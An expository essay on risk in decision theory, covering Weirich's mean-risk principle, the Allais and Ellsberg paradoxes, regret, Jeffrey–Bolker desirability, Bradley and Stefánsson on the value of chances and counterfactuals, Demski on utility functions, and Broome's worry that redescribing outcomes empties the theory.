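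He thinks rationality fixes how much a person should mind the chance of a bad event. If a burst pipe has a utility of −300, a 1% chance of one should count as −3, and anyone who minds it more is making a mistake. He is more permissive about volatility. A rational person has some aversion to it when she considers it in isolation, but how much is up to her. She may also welcome a risk as a means to something else, like a debtor who needs to win an unlikely bet.

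Weirich's mean-risk principle adds two quantities to get the utility of an act. One is its expected utility ignoring its risk. The other is the intrinsic utility of the risk, which is how good or bad the agent finds the risk taken by itself. If *v*(*x*ᵢ) is the value of an outcome apart from the risk and ρ(*a*) is the intrinsic utility of the risk of act *a*, then

$$U(a) = \sum_i p_i\,v(x_i) + \rho(a).$$

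For Nora's toss this is 50 − 10 = 40, the same as before, because subtracting 10 from every world lowers the average by 10. Investors use a similar rule when they weigh a fund's expected return against its volatility, and Weirich derives their rule from his own for cases in which only money, risk and their sources matter.

Some theorists object that expected utility already takes account of risk, so including risk in the outcome counts it twice. Weirich replies that risk is part of what a risky option brings about, and that leaving it out would make the calculation unreliable. Whether we count it twice depends on where the utilities come from. Suppose we use the lottery method on Nora, and risk lowers the value to her of any lottery between $100 and nothing by 10. She will be indifferent between $50 and a 60% chance of $100, since 60 − 10 = 50. With 0 for nothing and 100 for $100, we would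 give $50 a utility of 60. That number already includes her dislike of risk, which is why it is higher than the expected utility of a coin toss for $100, which is 50. If we subtracted another 10 from the coin toss, we would count the same dislike again. The mean-risk principle therefore needs utilities found in some other way.

The principle also covers the small bets in Rabin's argument. Suppose a woman values every dollar equally but counts a bet's risk as a loss equal to a twentieth of its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results lie from their average. An even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 gains her $5 on average, but its standard deviation is $105, so she counts the risk as a loss of $5.25 and refuses. Yet she will risk $1,000 at the same odds for any prize above about $1,105. Her choices on even-chance bets exactly match those of someone who follows Buchak's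 formula and assigns a weight of 0.475 to a probability of one half, so we can't tell from how people bet on coin tosses whether risk belongs in the outcomes or in the formula.

Unknown probabilities are another source of risk. In a simple form of Ellsberg's problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 red and green balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin took this as a reason to go beyond expected utility. Weirich answers that a bet on the unknown urn is riskier because the probabilities are less reliable. Suppose someone gives each colour a probability of one half in both urns, so that a $100 bet on either colour is worth 50 before its risk is counted. If risk lowers the bet's value by 15 at the unknown urn and by 10 at the known one, the bet is worth 35 at the first and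 40 at the second.

### A price on Allais's gambles

We can treat Allais's choices the same way, again assigning utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

| Option | Average without risk | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.102 | 0.319 |
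| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.313 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.600 |

If the risk of B lowers utility by more than 0.09 in every world, the sure million is better than B. D, the other common choice, is still better than C as long as the risk of D lowers utility by less than 0.09 more than the risk of C does. Both conditions hold for someone who hates the thought of gambling away a sure million but sees the two long shots as much the same. She might subtract 0.15 for the risk of B and 0.05 each for the risks of C and D.

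It is hard to find a measure of risk that lowers the utilities by the right amounts. Weirich suggests that variance works in some cases, but it doesn't work here. We would have to multiply the variance by at least 0.89 to put A ahead of B, but by no more than 0.34 to keep D ahead of C. Changing the utility of $5 million doesn't help, as long as D has a higher average utility than C. The standard deviation works, but only with a multiplier between about 0.283 and 0.313. Someone who uses 0.3, however, would turn down a free ticket with a 5% chance of a million dollars, because its average utility is 0.05 and she would subtract 0.065 for its risk.

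Thoma and Weisberg object to Buchak that life after winning a million is itself uncertain. Weirich cannot easily dismiss this objection, because his outcomes are whole worlds. If the rest of life varies independently of the prize with a standard deviation of only 0.05, no multiplier yields both of Allais's choices. Buchak's formula with *r*(*p*) = *p*² still yields both at almost twice that standard deviation.

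Weirich is not committed to either measure. He says that variance neglects some of the factors that affect an act's risk, and in his earlier paper he declined to adopt any method because the assessment of risk was still unsettled. The agent must then judge, for each gamble, how much its risk lowers the act's utility. This allows Allais's choices but doesn't predict them, and critics could object that a theory this permissive is empty. Weirich also concedes that worlds described so fully are hard to evaluate in practice, but he thinks decision theory needs sound foundations more than rules of thumb.

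### Regret in the losing world

An older way of redescribing Allais's problem adds regret about the missed million to the outcome in which the agent takes B and gets nothing. If this regret lowers the utility of getting nothing by *R*, option B has an expected utility of 1.09 − 0.01*R*, which is less than 1 only if *R* is above 9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. Weirich needs a reduction of only 0.09 because risk lowers the agent's utility in every world, while regret lowers it in only one world out of a hundred.

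The second choice is harder to explain. Suppose the same hundred numbered tickets decide all four options. On ticket 1, D pays nothing and C would have paid a million, exactly as with B and A. An agent who regrets the missed million in the first choice should regret it just as much in the second. With *R* above 9, D is worth less than 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, the value of C, so she chooses C. Her preferences then fit the sure-thing principle, but we set out to explain a preference for D.

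If separate draws decide C and D, regret can again make her prefer D. Suppose regret matters only when she ends up with nothing, and that it subtracts 10 if she missed a million and 12 if she missed 5 million. She still prefers A to B, because A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99. Option D is now worth 0.20 − 0.90 × 0.11 × 10 = −0.79, and C is worth 0.11 − 0.89 × 0.10 × 12, or about −0.96. So she makes both of Allais's choices, and her ranking of the money lotteries violates Independence. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find that theories of regret and disappointment in general, once properly worked out, either preserve Independence or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

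Weirich would include both risk and regret in an act's outcome. He argues that if outcomes are only sums of money, we need an extra rule for each thing they leave out, and that these rules may conflict because how much an agent minds a risk can depend on how much she expects to regret it. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish his proposal from the redescriptions they criticise, since his main aim is to give an adequate account of risk rather than to protect axioms from counterexamples.

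### Do the utilities depend on themselves?

To value a world in which she tossed the coin, Nora has to know how bad the risk was. But if the risk is the spread of utilities across the possible worlds, she has to know those utilities first. Weirich accepts that the risk and the utilities depend on each other, and holds that in normal cases they settle into an equilibrium.

In Nora's case the values settle immediately. Suppose the risk lowers the value of each world by a tenth of the gap between them. Before we count the risk, the worlds are at 0 and 100, so each loses 10. Their values become −10 and 90, and the gap is still 100, because subtracting the same amount from every world doesn't change the differences between them.

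Now suppose she minds having gambled more when she loses than when she wins, so that the risk lowers the value of the losing world by three tenths of the gap and that of the winning world by one tenth. The values become −30 and 90, which widens the gap to 120. Recalculating from this gap gives reductions of 36 and 12, so the values become −36 and 88 and the gap becomes 124. If we continue, the gap approaches 125, with the worlds at −37.5 and 87.5, and the toss is worth 25.

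This doesn't always work. If losing lowered Nora's utility by 1.3 times the gap, the gap would grow to 220, then 364, and so on without limit, and the toss could not be assigned a utility. For abnormal cases Weirich falls back on a rule of the statistician I. J. Good, which permits any option that maximises expected utility on at least one of the candidate assignments of probabilities and utilities. Weirich has in mind assignments that form an unstable cycle, but Nora's numbers never return to earlier values, so she has no cycle to apply the rule to. Still, few people would mind a lost gamble more than the whole difference between losing and winning, and I don't think such a case refutes the view.

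We could also avoid the circle by measuring the spread before we count the risk. Nora's toss then has a gap of 100, however she feels about gambling. This fits the mean-risk principle, whose first term already ignores the risk. But this approach assumes that $100 has a definite value for her apart from how she got it, and her choices among gambles may not reveal that value.

### Why preferences are not enough

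Bob, with *r*(*p*) = *p*², values the toss for $100 at 25. We can turn him into an expected-utility maximiser in at least three ways:

| Where we put the discount | Utility of losing | Utility of winning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both worlds, as a cost of risk | −25 | 75 | 25 |
| In the losing world, as regret | −50 | 100 | 25 |
| In the winning world | 0 | 50 | 25 |

The last row uses a method from Pettigrew's blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). The method assigns a utility to each pair of an outcome and an act, and includes Buchak's risk weights in those utilities. Bob's risk function gives winning a weight of ¼, which is half its probability of ½, so $100 won on this toss has half the utility of $100 received for certain.

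Bob's preference for $50 over the toss fits all three rows. A constructivist can choose whichever row is most convenient, because she thinks utilities only summarise preferences. Weirich has to choose the first, because only that row fits his explanation that the agent dislikes the risk in every world.

We could not find the utility of having won $100 on a fair toss by asking the agent about more lotteries. We would have to offer the whole world in which the agent won that way as the prize in another lottery, say with a 10% chance of winning. But then the agent would have run the risk of the new lottery, so the prize would be a different world.

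Weirich takes utilities to be strengths of desire and probabilities to be strengths of belief, both of which an agent has independently of her preferences among gambles. *Risk as a Consequence* (Weirich 2016) argues that whether we should describe consequences narrowly or broadly depends on whether we evaluate options by preferences alone or also by probabilities and utilities defined this way.

In return, Weirich gets a principle that applies to a single choice. Suppose Nora takes the toss, which is worth 40 to her, when she could have had $45. If maximising expected utility only means choosing *as if* one maximised it, we can't fault her until we have seen enough of her other choices to find an inconsistency. On Weirich's version, she has already made a mistake, because she chose the option she wanted less. This answers the complaint that "maximise expected utility" stops being advice once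 we define utility by preference.

*Risk as a Consequence* has to defend realism about utility. It also has to specify when the agent's feelings count, because it allows attitudes to a risk to change once the risk is past. Nora might dread the toss beforehand and stop minding as soon as she has won. The winning world still contains the fact that she gambled, but it is no longer clear that it should lose 10 points for it. The paper evaluates an option from the agent's perspective in the world that the option produces. To deduct the full 10 points in Nora's case, we would have to take her perspective before the coin lands.

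Bob is a harder case, since he only thinks that securing $50 is the better plan. If we subtract 25 from both his worlds, we predict his choice but misdescribe his reason for it. Weirich could say that Bob lacks an aversion to volatility that rationality requires. But without that aversion Bob ought to be indifferent between $50 and the toss, which Buchak denies. Saying that the outcomes now include everything he cares about doesn't settle their dispute, which is about how to combine the outcomes.

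A result in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory raises a further question about the idea that every risk is bad in itself. In that theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen (2021), in *The intrinsic value of risky prospects*, study an extension of it by Stefánsson and Bradley. They show that, much as in the mean-risk principle, we can divide the value of any lottery into an instrumental part, which comes from the prizes, and an intrinsic part, which comes from the way the lottery distributes the chances. They also prove that when an agent is sure to face one of a set of lotteries, the intrinsic values of those lotteries, weighted by how probable she considers each, add up to zero, so they can't all be negative.

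For example, suppose a woman is equally likely to face either of two lotteries for $100. The first gives her a 25% chance of winning, and its risk lowers the desirability of every world in which she faces it by 10. The second gives her a 75% chance, and its risk lowers the desirability by 2. Since she could win $100 in either lottery, the desirability of winning is a weighted average over both, which is 96. The desirability of winning nothing is likewise −8. Weighting these two figures by the chances of winning and losing gives 18 for the first lottery and 70 for the second. Their actual desirabilities are 15 and 73, so their intrinsic values are −3 and +3. The second lottery therefore has positive intrinsic value, even though its risk makes every world in which she faces it worse.

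The two accounts are compatible because they use different baselines. Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen compare each lottery with the risks the woman expects to run on the way to a prize, while Weirich compares it with no risk at all. But in Jeffrey's theory, the value of "she wins $100" already includes the risks she might run to win it. To state his principle in that theory, Weirich would have to specify a world in which she gets the money without any risk, even if she is certain that no such world is available.

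## What if people value chances and missed alternatives in themselves?

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey gave up the division into acts, states and outcomes. His agent has beliefs and desires about propositions of any kind, such as that she leaves the umbrella at home, that it rains, or that she wins $100 on a coin toss. Propositions about chances, or about what would have happened if she had chosen differently, can therefore have value in themselves. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson use this to argue that people who make Allais's and Ellsberg's choices may be maximising a single function.

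### Desirability as an average

Suppose a proposition *A* can come true in several ways, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, that exclude each other. Its desirability is

$$V(A) = \sum_i P(A_i \mid A)\,V(A_i),$$

where *P*(*A*ᵢ | *A*) is the probability of *A*ᵢ if *A* is true.

With a 0.4 probability of rain and the walker's utilities of 10 (dry and free), 7 (dry and encumbered) and 0 (wet), Jeffrey's formula again gives 7 for taking the umbrella and 6 for leaving it. It also gives the weather a desirability. If she is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, whatever the weather, rain has a desirability of ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5 and dry weather has one of ½ × 7 + ½ × 10 = 8.5. Her morning as a whole has a desirability of 6.5, whether we average over her acts (½ × 7 + ½ × 6) or over the weather (0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 8.5). Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, count this agreement as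 an advantage over Savage's theory, in which coarse and fine descriptions of the same problem can lead to different advice.

For Jeffrey, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and the act can affect how probable its results are. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 10 and failing at 0, and revising lowers each value by 2. Not revising is then better whether she passes or fails. But if revising raises her chance of passing from 40% to 80%, it has a desirability of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6, while not revising has only 4. Savage has to exclude such cases by choosing states that do not depend on the act. Jeffrey allows them and does not need the sure-thing principle.

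### How much do preferences settle?

Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory in 1966. The agent's preferences between propositions must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must also satisfy averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that if *A* and *B* can't both be true, "*A* or *B*" ranks between them. Impartiality connects preference with probability. Suppose she finds *A* and *B* equally good and *C* better than both. If *A* is more probable than *B*, "*A* or *C*" is worse news than "*B* or *C*", because it makes *C* less likely. So if she ranks "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*" equally, *A* and *B* must be equally probable. Impartiality requires her to keep ranking them equally when we replace *C* with any other proposition that excludes both *A* and *B*.

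Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, and their axioms settle the utilities apart from the zero and the unit. Bolker's axioms leave more open. If we give a proposition that is certain to be true a desirability of 0, we can replace *P* and *V* by

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\big(1 + cV(A)\big), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{aV(A)}{1 + cV(A)},$$

for any positive *a* and any *c* that keeps 1 + *cV*(*A*) above zero for every proposition. The ranking stays the same and the averaging formula still holds.

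For the walker, we first subtract 6.5 from every value, so that rain has a desirability of −3. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the probability of rain falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Her preferences fit a 28% probability of rain as well as they fit a 40% probability, provided we also change her desires. The constant *c* must be 0 only if her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

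Propositions about chances help to close this gap. Suppose that if she knows a coin has a ½ chance of landing heads, we require her to believe to degree ½ that it will land heads. If she cares how it lands, any *c* other than 0 would move that degree of belief away from ½.

### Chance Neutrality and Linearity

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, treat a lottery as a proposition *L* that specifies the chance *x*ᵢ of each prize *A*ᵢ. They then define two conditions:

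| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Chance Neutrality | Once the agent knows which prize she has, it doesn't matter what chance she had of getting it. | *V*(*A*ᵢ and *L*) = *V*(*A*ᵢ) |
| Linearity | A lottery is worth the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their chances. | *V*(*L*) = Σ *x*ᵢ*V*(*A*ᵢ) |

A driver arrives home safely and finds that one of her wheels was about to come off. According to Chance Neutrality, the danger makes her evening no worse, because there was no accident.

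Chance Neutrality and David Lewis's Principal Principle together imply Linearity. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of a lottery *L* is the average of *V*(*A*ᵢ and *L*), weighted by how probable the agent considers each prize *A*ᵢ given *L*. The Principal Principle requires her degrees of belief to match the chances she knows, so the weights are the chances *x*ᵢ. Chance Neutrality then lets us replace *V*(*A*ᵢ and *L*) with *V*(*A*ᵢ), which gives Linearity. So if rationality requires the Principal Principle but not Linearity, it can't require Chance Neutrality.

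Stefánsson and Bradley defend the Principal Principle with the example of a woman who knows that one ticket has a 30% chance of winning and another has a 20% chance. Her degrees of belief are the other way round, so she would choose the worse ticket. They use Rabin's argument about small bets against Linearity.

They also describe people who care about chances. A mountaineer wants to avoid death and injury, but a climb with no danger is worth little to her. A man doesn't want his father's spare watch, but he is outraged when his father simply gives it to his sibling, and content once a coin toss decides who gets it. One could object that the climber values risk only as a means to excitement or admiration. They answer that she would value a simulated climb much less even if it were just as exciting, and that she wants admiration only if she deserves it for facing a real danger. In the case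 of the watch, having a chance is part of equal treatment, not a means to it.

Sometimes a chance matters only as evidence. For example, a patient who learns that her disease is extremely rare may infer that nobody has developed a treatment. Restating Chance Neutrality for worlds that settle everything except the chances excludes such cases, and the derivation still works.

Someone who rejects Chance Neutrality can still accept Independence. Suppose the desirability a woman assigns to any lottery is the square root of its expected utility. She ranks lotteries exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does, so she obeys all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but she violates Linearity. Bradley (2014), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, shows that this violation matters when she doesn't know the chances.

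### One function for both paradoxes

Bradley's simplified version of Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are either all black or all yellow, and the agent considers both cases equally likely. Each bet gives her a chance of winning $100 that depends on what is in the urn. Suppose a chance *p* of winning $100 is worth √*p* to her, where a sure $100 is worth 1, so the first few percentage points add the most value.

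| Bet | Chance of winning if 60 are black | Chance of winning if 60 are yellow | Average desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 0.789 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

She makes Ellsberg's choices, although she has a single probability function and averages as Savage requires. If she gives red and black the same probability, Buchak's formula assigns both bets the same value, so it can't explain her first choice.

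Allais's choices require more, because no ranking by expected utility yields them, with or without a square root. But we can take the risk-weighted values of his four options from Buchak's theory, with *r*(*p*) = *p*², and let the desirability of each option be the fourth root:

| Option | Risk-weighted value | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 0.9901 | 0.998 |
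| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.0121 | 0.332 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.02 | 0.376 |

She prefers A to B and D to C. The fourth root of *p*² is √*p*, so this is the same function that produced Ellsberg's choices. Taking the root affects only how she averages over chances she is unsure of, not how she ranks lotteries with known chances.

Stefánsson and Bradley argue that such a function describes desires. They reason that we try to make the world fit our desires, and that risk-averse people do this when they hedge their bets.

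The theory permits many other functions, and we can't determine which one is right from choices among lotteries. In data from Kahneman and Tversky, the median person valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a 50% chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that these figures are only exchange rates between chances and money, so we can't use them to work out separately how the value of money rises with its amount and how the value of a chance rises with its size.

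Bradley suggests testing the theory with losses. If people simply dislike unknown probabilities, they should also avoid them when they stand to lose $100. But suppose the first few points of probability also matter most for losses, so that a chance *p* of losing $100 has a desirability of −√*p*. A bet that loses on red then has a desirability of −0.577, and one that loses on black has a desirability of −0.408, so the agent now prefers the bet with the unknown probability. Some experiments found this reversal, while others found little preference either way. Bradley's theory also allows curves for losses that produce no reversal, so failing to find one would not refute it.

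### A coin toss for a kidney

Two patients, Ruth and Samir, need the only available kidney equally badly and have equal claims to it. Many people think a hospital should toss a coin rather than simply give it to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond raised a problem of this kind in 1967. If *u*(*R*) and *u*(*S*) are the values of Ruth's and Samir's getting the kidney, the toss is worth their average, ½*u*(*R*) + ½*u*(*S*), which can't be higher than both *u*(*R*) and *u*(*S*).

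Buchak's theory doesn't help here, because her formula never values a gamble above its best prize.

The toss can be better for the patients if each increase in their chance of getting the kidney is worth less to them than the one before. Suppose a chance *p* of the kidney is worth √*p* to each patient and the hospital adds up these values. Giving both an equal chance yields a total of √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41, while giving the kidney to either patient yields 1. Bradley offers this as a utilitarian argument for lotteries, but sees a difficulty when the patients value chances differently. If a chance *p* is worth √*p* to Ruth but only *p* to Samir, the best lottery gives Ruth a chance of ¼ and Samir a chance of ¾. Its total is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, compared with 1.21 for a fair coin.

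Ruth would get the smaller chance only because of her attitude to chances, which seems irrelevant to her claim. Bradley replies that how much a chance contributes to a person's good might not vary with her preferences, though he doesn't know whether this is true. He adds that if Ruth gets more welfare from a given chance than Samir does, equalising their welfare requires giving Samir a larger one. But when people call the coin fair, they mean that the patient who lost could have won just as easily, and they don't seem to have equal welfare in mind.

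### What would have happened otherwise

Bradley and Stefánsson therefore extend Jeffrey's theory to counterfactuals. In the simplest case, they assign a utility to each pair of worlds. The first world in each pair is the actual one, and the second is the one that would have been actual under some supposition, such as that the coin had landed tails. A proposition is a set of such pairs, and its desirability is still the average utility of the ways it could be true.

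Suppose the coin lands heads and Samir gets the kidney. We can give this a value of 1 if Ruth would have got it on tails, and 0.8 if Samir would have got it either way. If we value Ruth's getting the kidney the same way, the toss is worth 1 and giving the kidney directly to either of them is worth 0.8. Diamond's contradiction disappears, because "Samir gets the kidney" no longer has the same value in both cases.

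They explain Allais's choices in a similar way. Winning nothing is worse if another choice would have guaranteed the agent a prize. This applies to B, because she refused a sure million, but not to D, because the alternative was another gamble. The explanation works even if the same hundred tickets decide all four options, when ordinary regret about the missed million would count equally against B and D.

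If $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, the penalty has to be more than nine times as bad as $1 million is good, as with regret. But if $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million only 1.15, B averages 1.005 without the penalty, so a penalty above 0.5 makes her prefer A. She still prefers D, worth 0.115, to C, worth 0.11. So the explanation is much more plausible for people who don't think $5 million is much better than $1 million.

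Paul Samuelson defended Independence in 1952 on the ground that only one of a gamble's outcomes will occur. Bradley and Stefánsson think this conflates two ideas. One is ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. The other is the idea behind the sure-thing principle, that the value of what would happen in one state does not depend on what would happen in another. Someone might be so fond of Samir that, even after the coin lands heads, she would be glad to know that he would have got the kidney on tails. She rejects ethical actualism, but she can still obey the sure-thing principle if she feels this way whoever gets the kidney on heads.

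They prove that, under a standard assumption about counterfactuals, an agent's desirabilities take the form of expected utilities exactly when two conditions hold. The agent must not care what would have happened otherwise, and she must regard what is true as probabilistically independent of what would have been true otherwise. The second condition is implausible in general. For example, if a prize is in one of two boxes and you find the first one empty, you can be certain you would have won by opening the second. They conclude that rationality doesn't require us to maximise expected utility.

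A follower of Savage would treat the location of the prize as a state of the world and calculate the value of opening each box as usual. So the example doesn't refute his theory when the states are well chosen, but it does count against the stronger requirement that the formula hold however we divide up the possibilities. Bradley and Stefánsson accept part of this reply but point out that Savage's theory still doesn't apply to people who care about what might have been. This seems right, though such people can still maximise expected utility in Weirich's sense if the description of each world includes what might have been.

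### Can someone dislike every risk?

Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen show that the intrinsic values of the lotteries an agent might face average to zero, which limits how people can value chances in this theory. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that her chance of winning $100 is 0, ½ or 1, and values these prospects at 0, 0.707 and 1. If facing the even chance raises the value of winning and of losing by the same amount, then winning has an overall desirability of 1.069 and losing has one of 0.069. The even chance is then worth 0.138 more than Linearity implies, and each of the two certain prospects is worth 0.069 less.

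This doesn't undermine the explanation of Ellsberg's choices, which depends only on how she compares different chances. But it makes her attitude to a single lottery harder to describe. If she learns that her chance of winning is ½, every way of winning that she still considers possible involves that chance, so she trivially satisfies Chance Neutrality, even if her attitude to the risk hasn't changed. Defenders of the theory can reply that Chance Neutrality concerns her attitudes across many possible chances. But they then have to say how she values chances that she is certain she doesn't face, and Jeffrey's theory assigns no desirability to propositions with probability zero.

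Nissan-Rozen also suggested to Bradley that the diminishing value of chances may only reflect the diminishing value of money. If you can sell an even chance of $100 for $50, that chance is worth at least as much to you as $50, and $50 may be more than half as good as $100. This could explain some choices about bets, but it doesn't apply in Ruth and Samir's hospital, where nobody can sell a chance of a kidney.

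In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), Mongin and Baccelli examine two parts of Bradley's larger project: how he uses Jeffrey's theory to judge whether expected-utility theory demands too much, and how he redescribes the outcomes in Ellsberg's problem. In their companion paper on redescription, they conclude that there is "no easy way out from the paradoxes of decision theory". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says they complain that redescription is ad hoc and unsystematic. He replies that every systematic theory has to specify what counts as an outcome, and that we can do so in a principled way, for example by taking outcomes to be whole worlds. Bradley and Stefánsson can add that they introduce only two kinds of proposition, and that Bolker's axioms apply to these as to any others.

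We also have reason to doubt that Jeffrey's theory is a neutral standard. Bob's dislike of letting a coin decide between $25 and the toss for $100 violates Averaging as well as Betweenness. If someone has already tossed the deciding coin in secret, Bob has either the $25 or the toss for $100, but doesn't know which. He values each of these at 25, so Averaging requires him to value his situation at 25 too, but he values it at 18.75. Adopting Jeffrey's axioms as common ground therefore already rules out Buchak's account of Bob. We can still represent his choices by saying that he dislikes certain chances, but he denies that this is his reason.

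### Does value have to start from worlds?

So far we have calculated the desirability of a proposition from the worlds in which it is true. Bolker's theorem doesn't need such worlds, and even assumes that we can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, so that no description is ever complete. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) uses this to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, a rational agent has a utility function over complete physical descriptions of the universe, and a computer could calculate the function's value for any such description as accurately as we like.

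His example is an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as an endless sequence of digits, with a 1 for each day the agent pushes the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that calculates a history's utility must give its answer after reading finitely many digits. If those digits are all zeros, it can't determine whether a 1 comes later. So no program can calculate this utility function, although the preference is easy to understand.

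The agent can still work with expectations, without ever having to evaluate an infinite history. Suppose it gives a probability of ½ to never pushing the button, ¼ to pushing it on the first day, ⅛ to the second, and so on. The expected utility is 0 at the start. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push the button is ⅓, and the expected utility is −3.33. After three days without a push, the expected utility is −7.78. Pushing the button now has a utility of 10, so the agent should push it.

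In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy objects that such expectations are not always computable either. Suppose a randomly chosen program starts running, and the agent pushes the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. We can calculate the probability of a push on any given day, but the probability that the agent will ever push the button is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. She also doubts that we need preferences like this. When a utility function makes such jumps, there may be no best plan. For example, if each day of delay brought a small reward, waiting one more day would always be better, but waiting forever would be worst of all.

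Demski wants to allow for as many coherent preferences as possible, in case some human preferences are of this kind. He proposes replacing exact expectations with estimates that improve over time and that nobody can easily exploit with bets. He borrows this idea from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. He admits that an agent using these estimates might put off pushing the button forever while still believing it will push it one day.

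John Wentworth questions whether an agent must be able to calculate its utility function. A general can see that one move improves the chances of victory more than another without being able to calculate the probability of winning the war. If an agent need not calculate its utility function, it can have the button function even though that function is not computable. Alex Mennen objects that people do seem to judge an act by its possible outcomes and their likelihood, and that Jeffrey's theory leaves out this step. Demski answers that Savage's outcomes must specify everything the agent cares about, which is far more than people imagine when they make a decision.

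He later conceded that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining separate claims. Utility need not be computable, and the worlds need not be physical descriptions. Anyone who has probabilities and utilities for worlds can use them to derive desirabilities for propositions, so the two approaches are compatible. The button example gives us reason to deny that an agent must evaluate complete worlds before it can evaluate anything else. But a utility function over worlds could still fit the agent's preferences, and we used one to describe the example.

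## Does describing outcomes more finely make the theory empty?

Weirich counts the risk of an act as part of its outcome, and Bradley and Stefánsson add chances and missed alternatives. Each addition lets some choices that look reasonable fit the theory. But if we can add anything we like, we can make every choice fit, including foolish ones, and the advice to maximise expected utility rules out nothing.

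### How to excuse any choice

The philosopher John Broome raised this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of a man called Maurice. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells the case. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, so no three numbers can represent them. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he stayed at home when he could have gone to Rome. We can therefore split staying at home into two outcomes:

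| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 1 |

In each of his three choices, Maurice now takes the option with the higher utility.

His explanation is plausible, but the method works without one. Whatever a person chooses, we can label each option with the set of options it came from, then assign a utility of 1 to the option she takes and 0 to those she leaves. She then maximises utility even if she chose at random.

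With gambles, finer descriptions also keep us from inferring what people believe from what they prefer. Suppose a man prefers a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100 to one with a 90% chance. If results of different tickets count as different outcomes, we can assign a utility of 1 to both winning and losing with the first ticket, and 0 to both with the second. The first ticket then has the higher average utility whatever probabilities we assign. As Pettigrew explains in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, an outcome that can result from only one act doesn't affect any other act's average utility, so we can't infer its utility from the agent's other preferences. Buchak calls this the proliferation of beliefs and desires.

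According to Baccelli and Mongin, Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that someone who redescribes Allais's problem must accept that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky argued in 1975 that if nothing limits how we interpret outcomes, the theory is empty both as a description of people and as a standard for them.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can fit the theory and thinks this is how it should be. For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and she would be pursuing her goal sensibly. The man with the tickets has still made a mistake if all he wants is money and he knows the chances, because relabelling the outcomes doesn't change what he wants. The theory is empty only if we let his choices alone determine his goals.

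### Where should the distinctions stop?

Broome suggests two ways to limit redescription. We could treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could draw as many distinctions as we like, but require the agent to be indifferent between outcomes unless their difference gives her a reason to prefer one. If looking like a coward is no reason to avoid staying at home, both rules give the two ways of staying at home the same utility, and Maurice's preferences are cyclic again.

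Broome directs this argument at followers of David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Moderate Humeans hold that rationality forbids certain combinations of preferences but never a single preference. They can't accept that rationality requires indifference between some outcomes, because that would forbid some single preferences. Broome argues that without such a requirement, they have to allow every pattern of choice.

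Schwarz points out an awkward consequence of Broome's first rule. Suppose a woman irrationally prefers one of two outcomes that differ in no way that matters, and pays a little to get it. The rule gives both outcomes the same utility, so it implies that she failed to maximise utility. Schwarz thinks she did what she should have done given her desire, but that the desire itself is irrational. Broome's second rule fits this diagnosis much better, since it allows her utilities to differ and counts the preference as irrational. But we would then need a theory of which desires are reasonable, and the axioms don't provide one.

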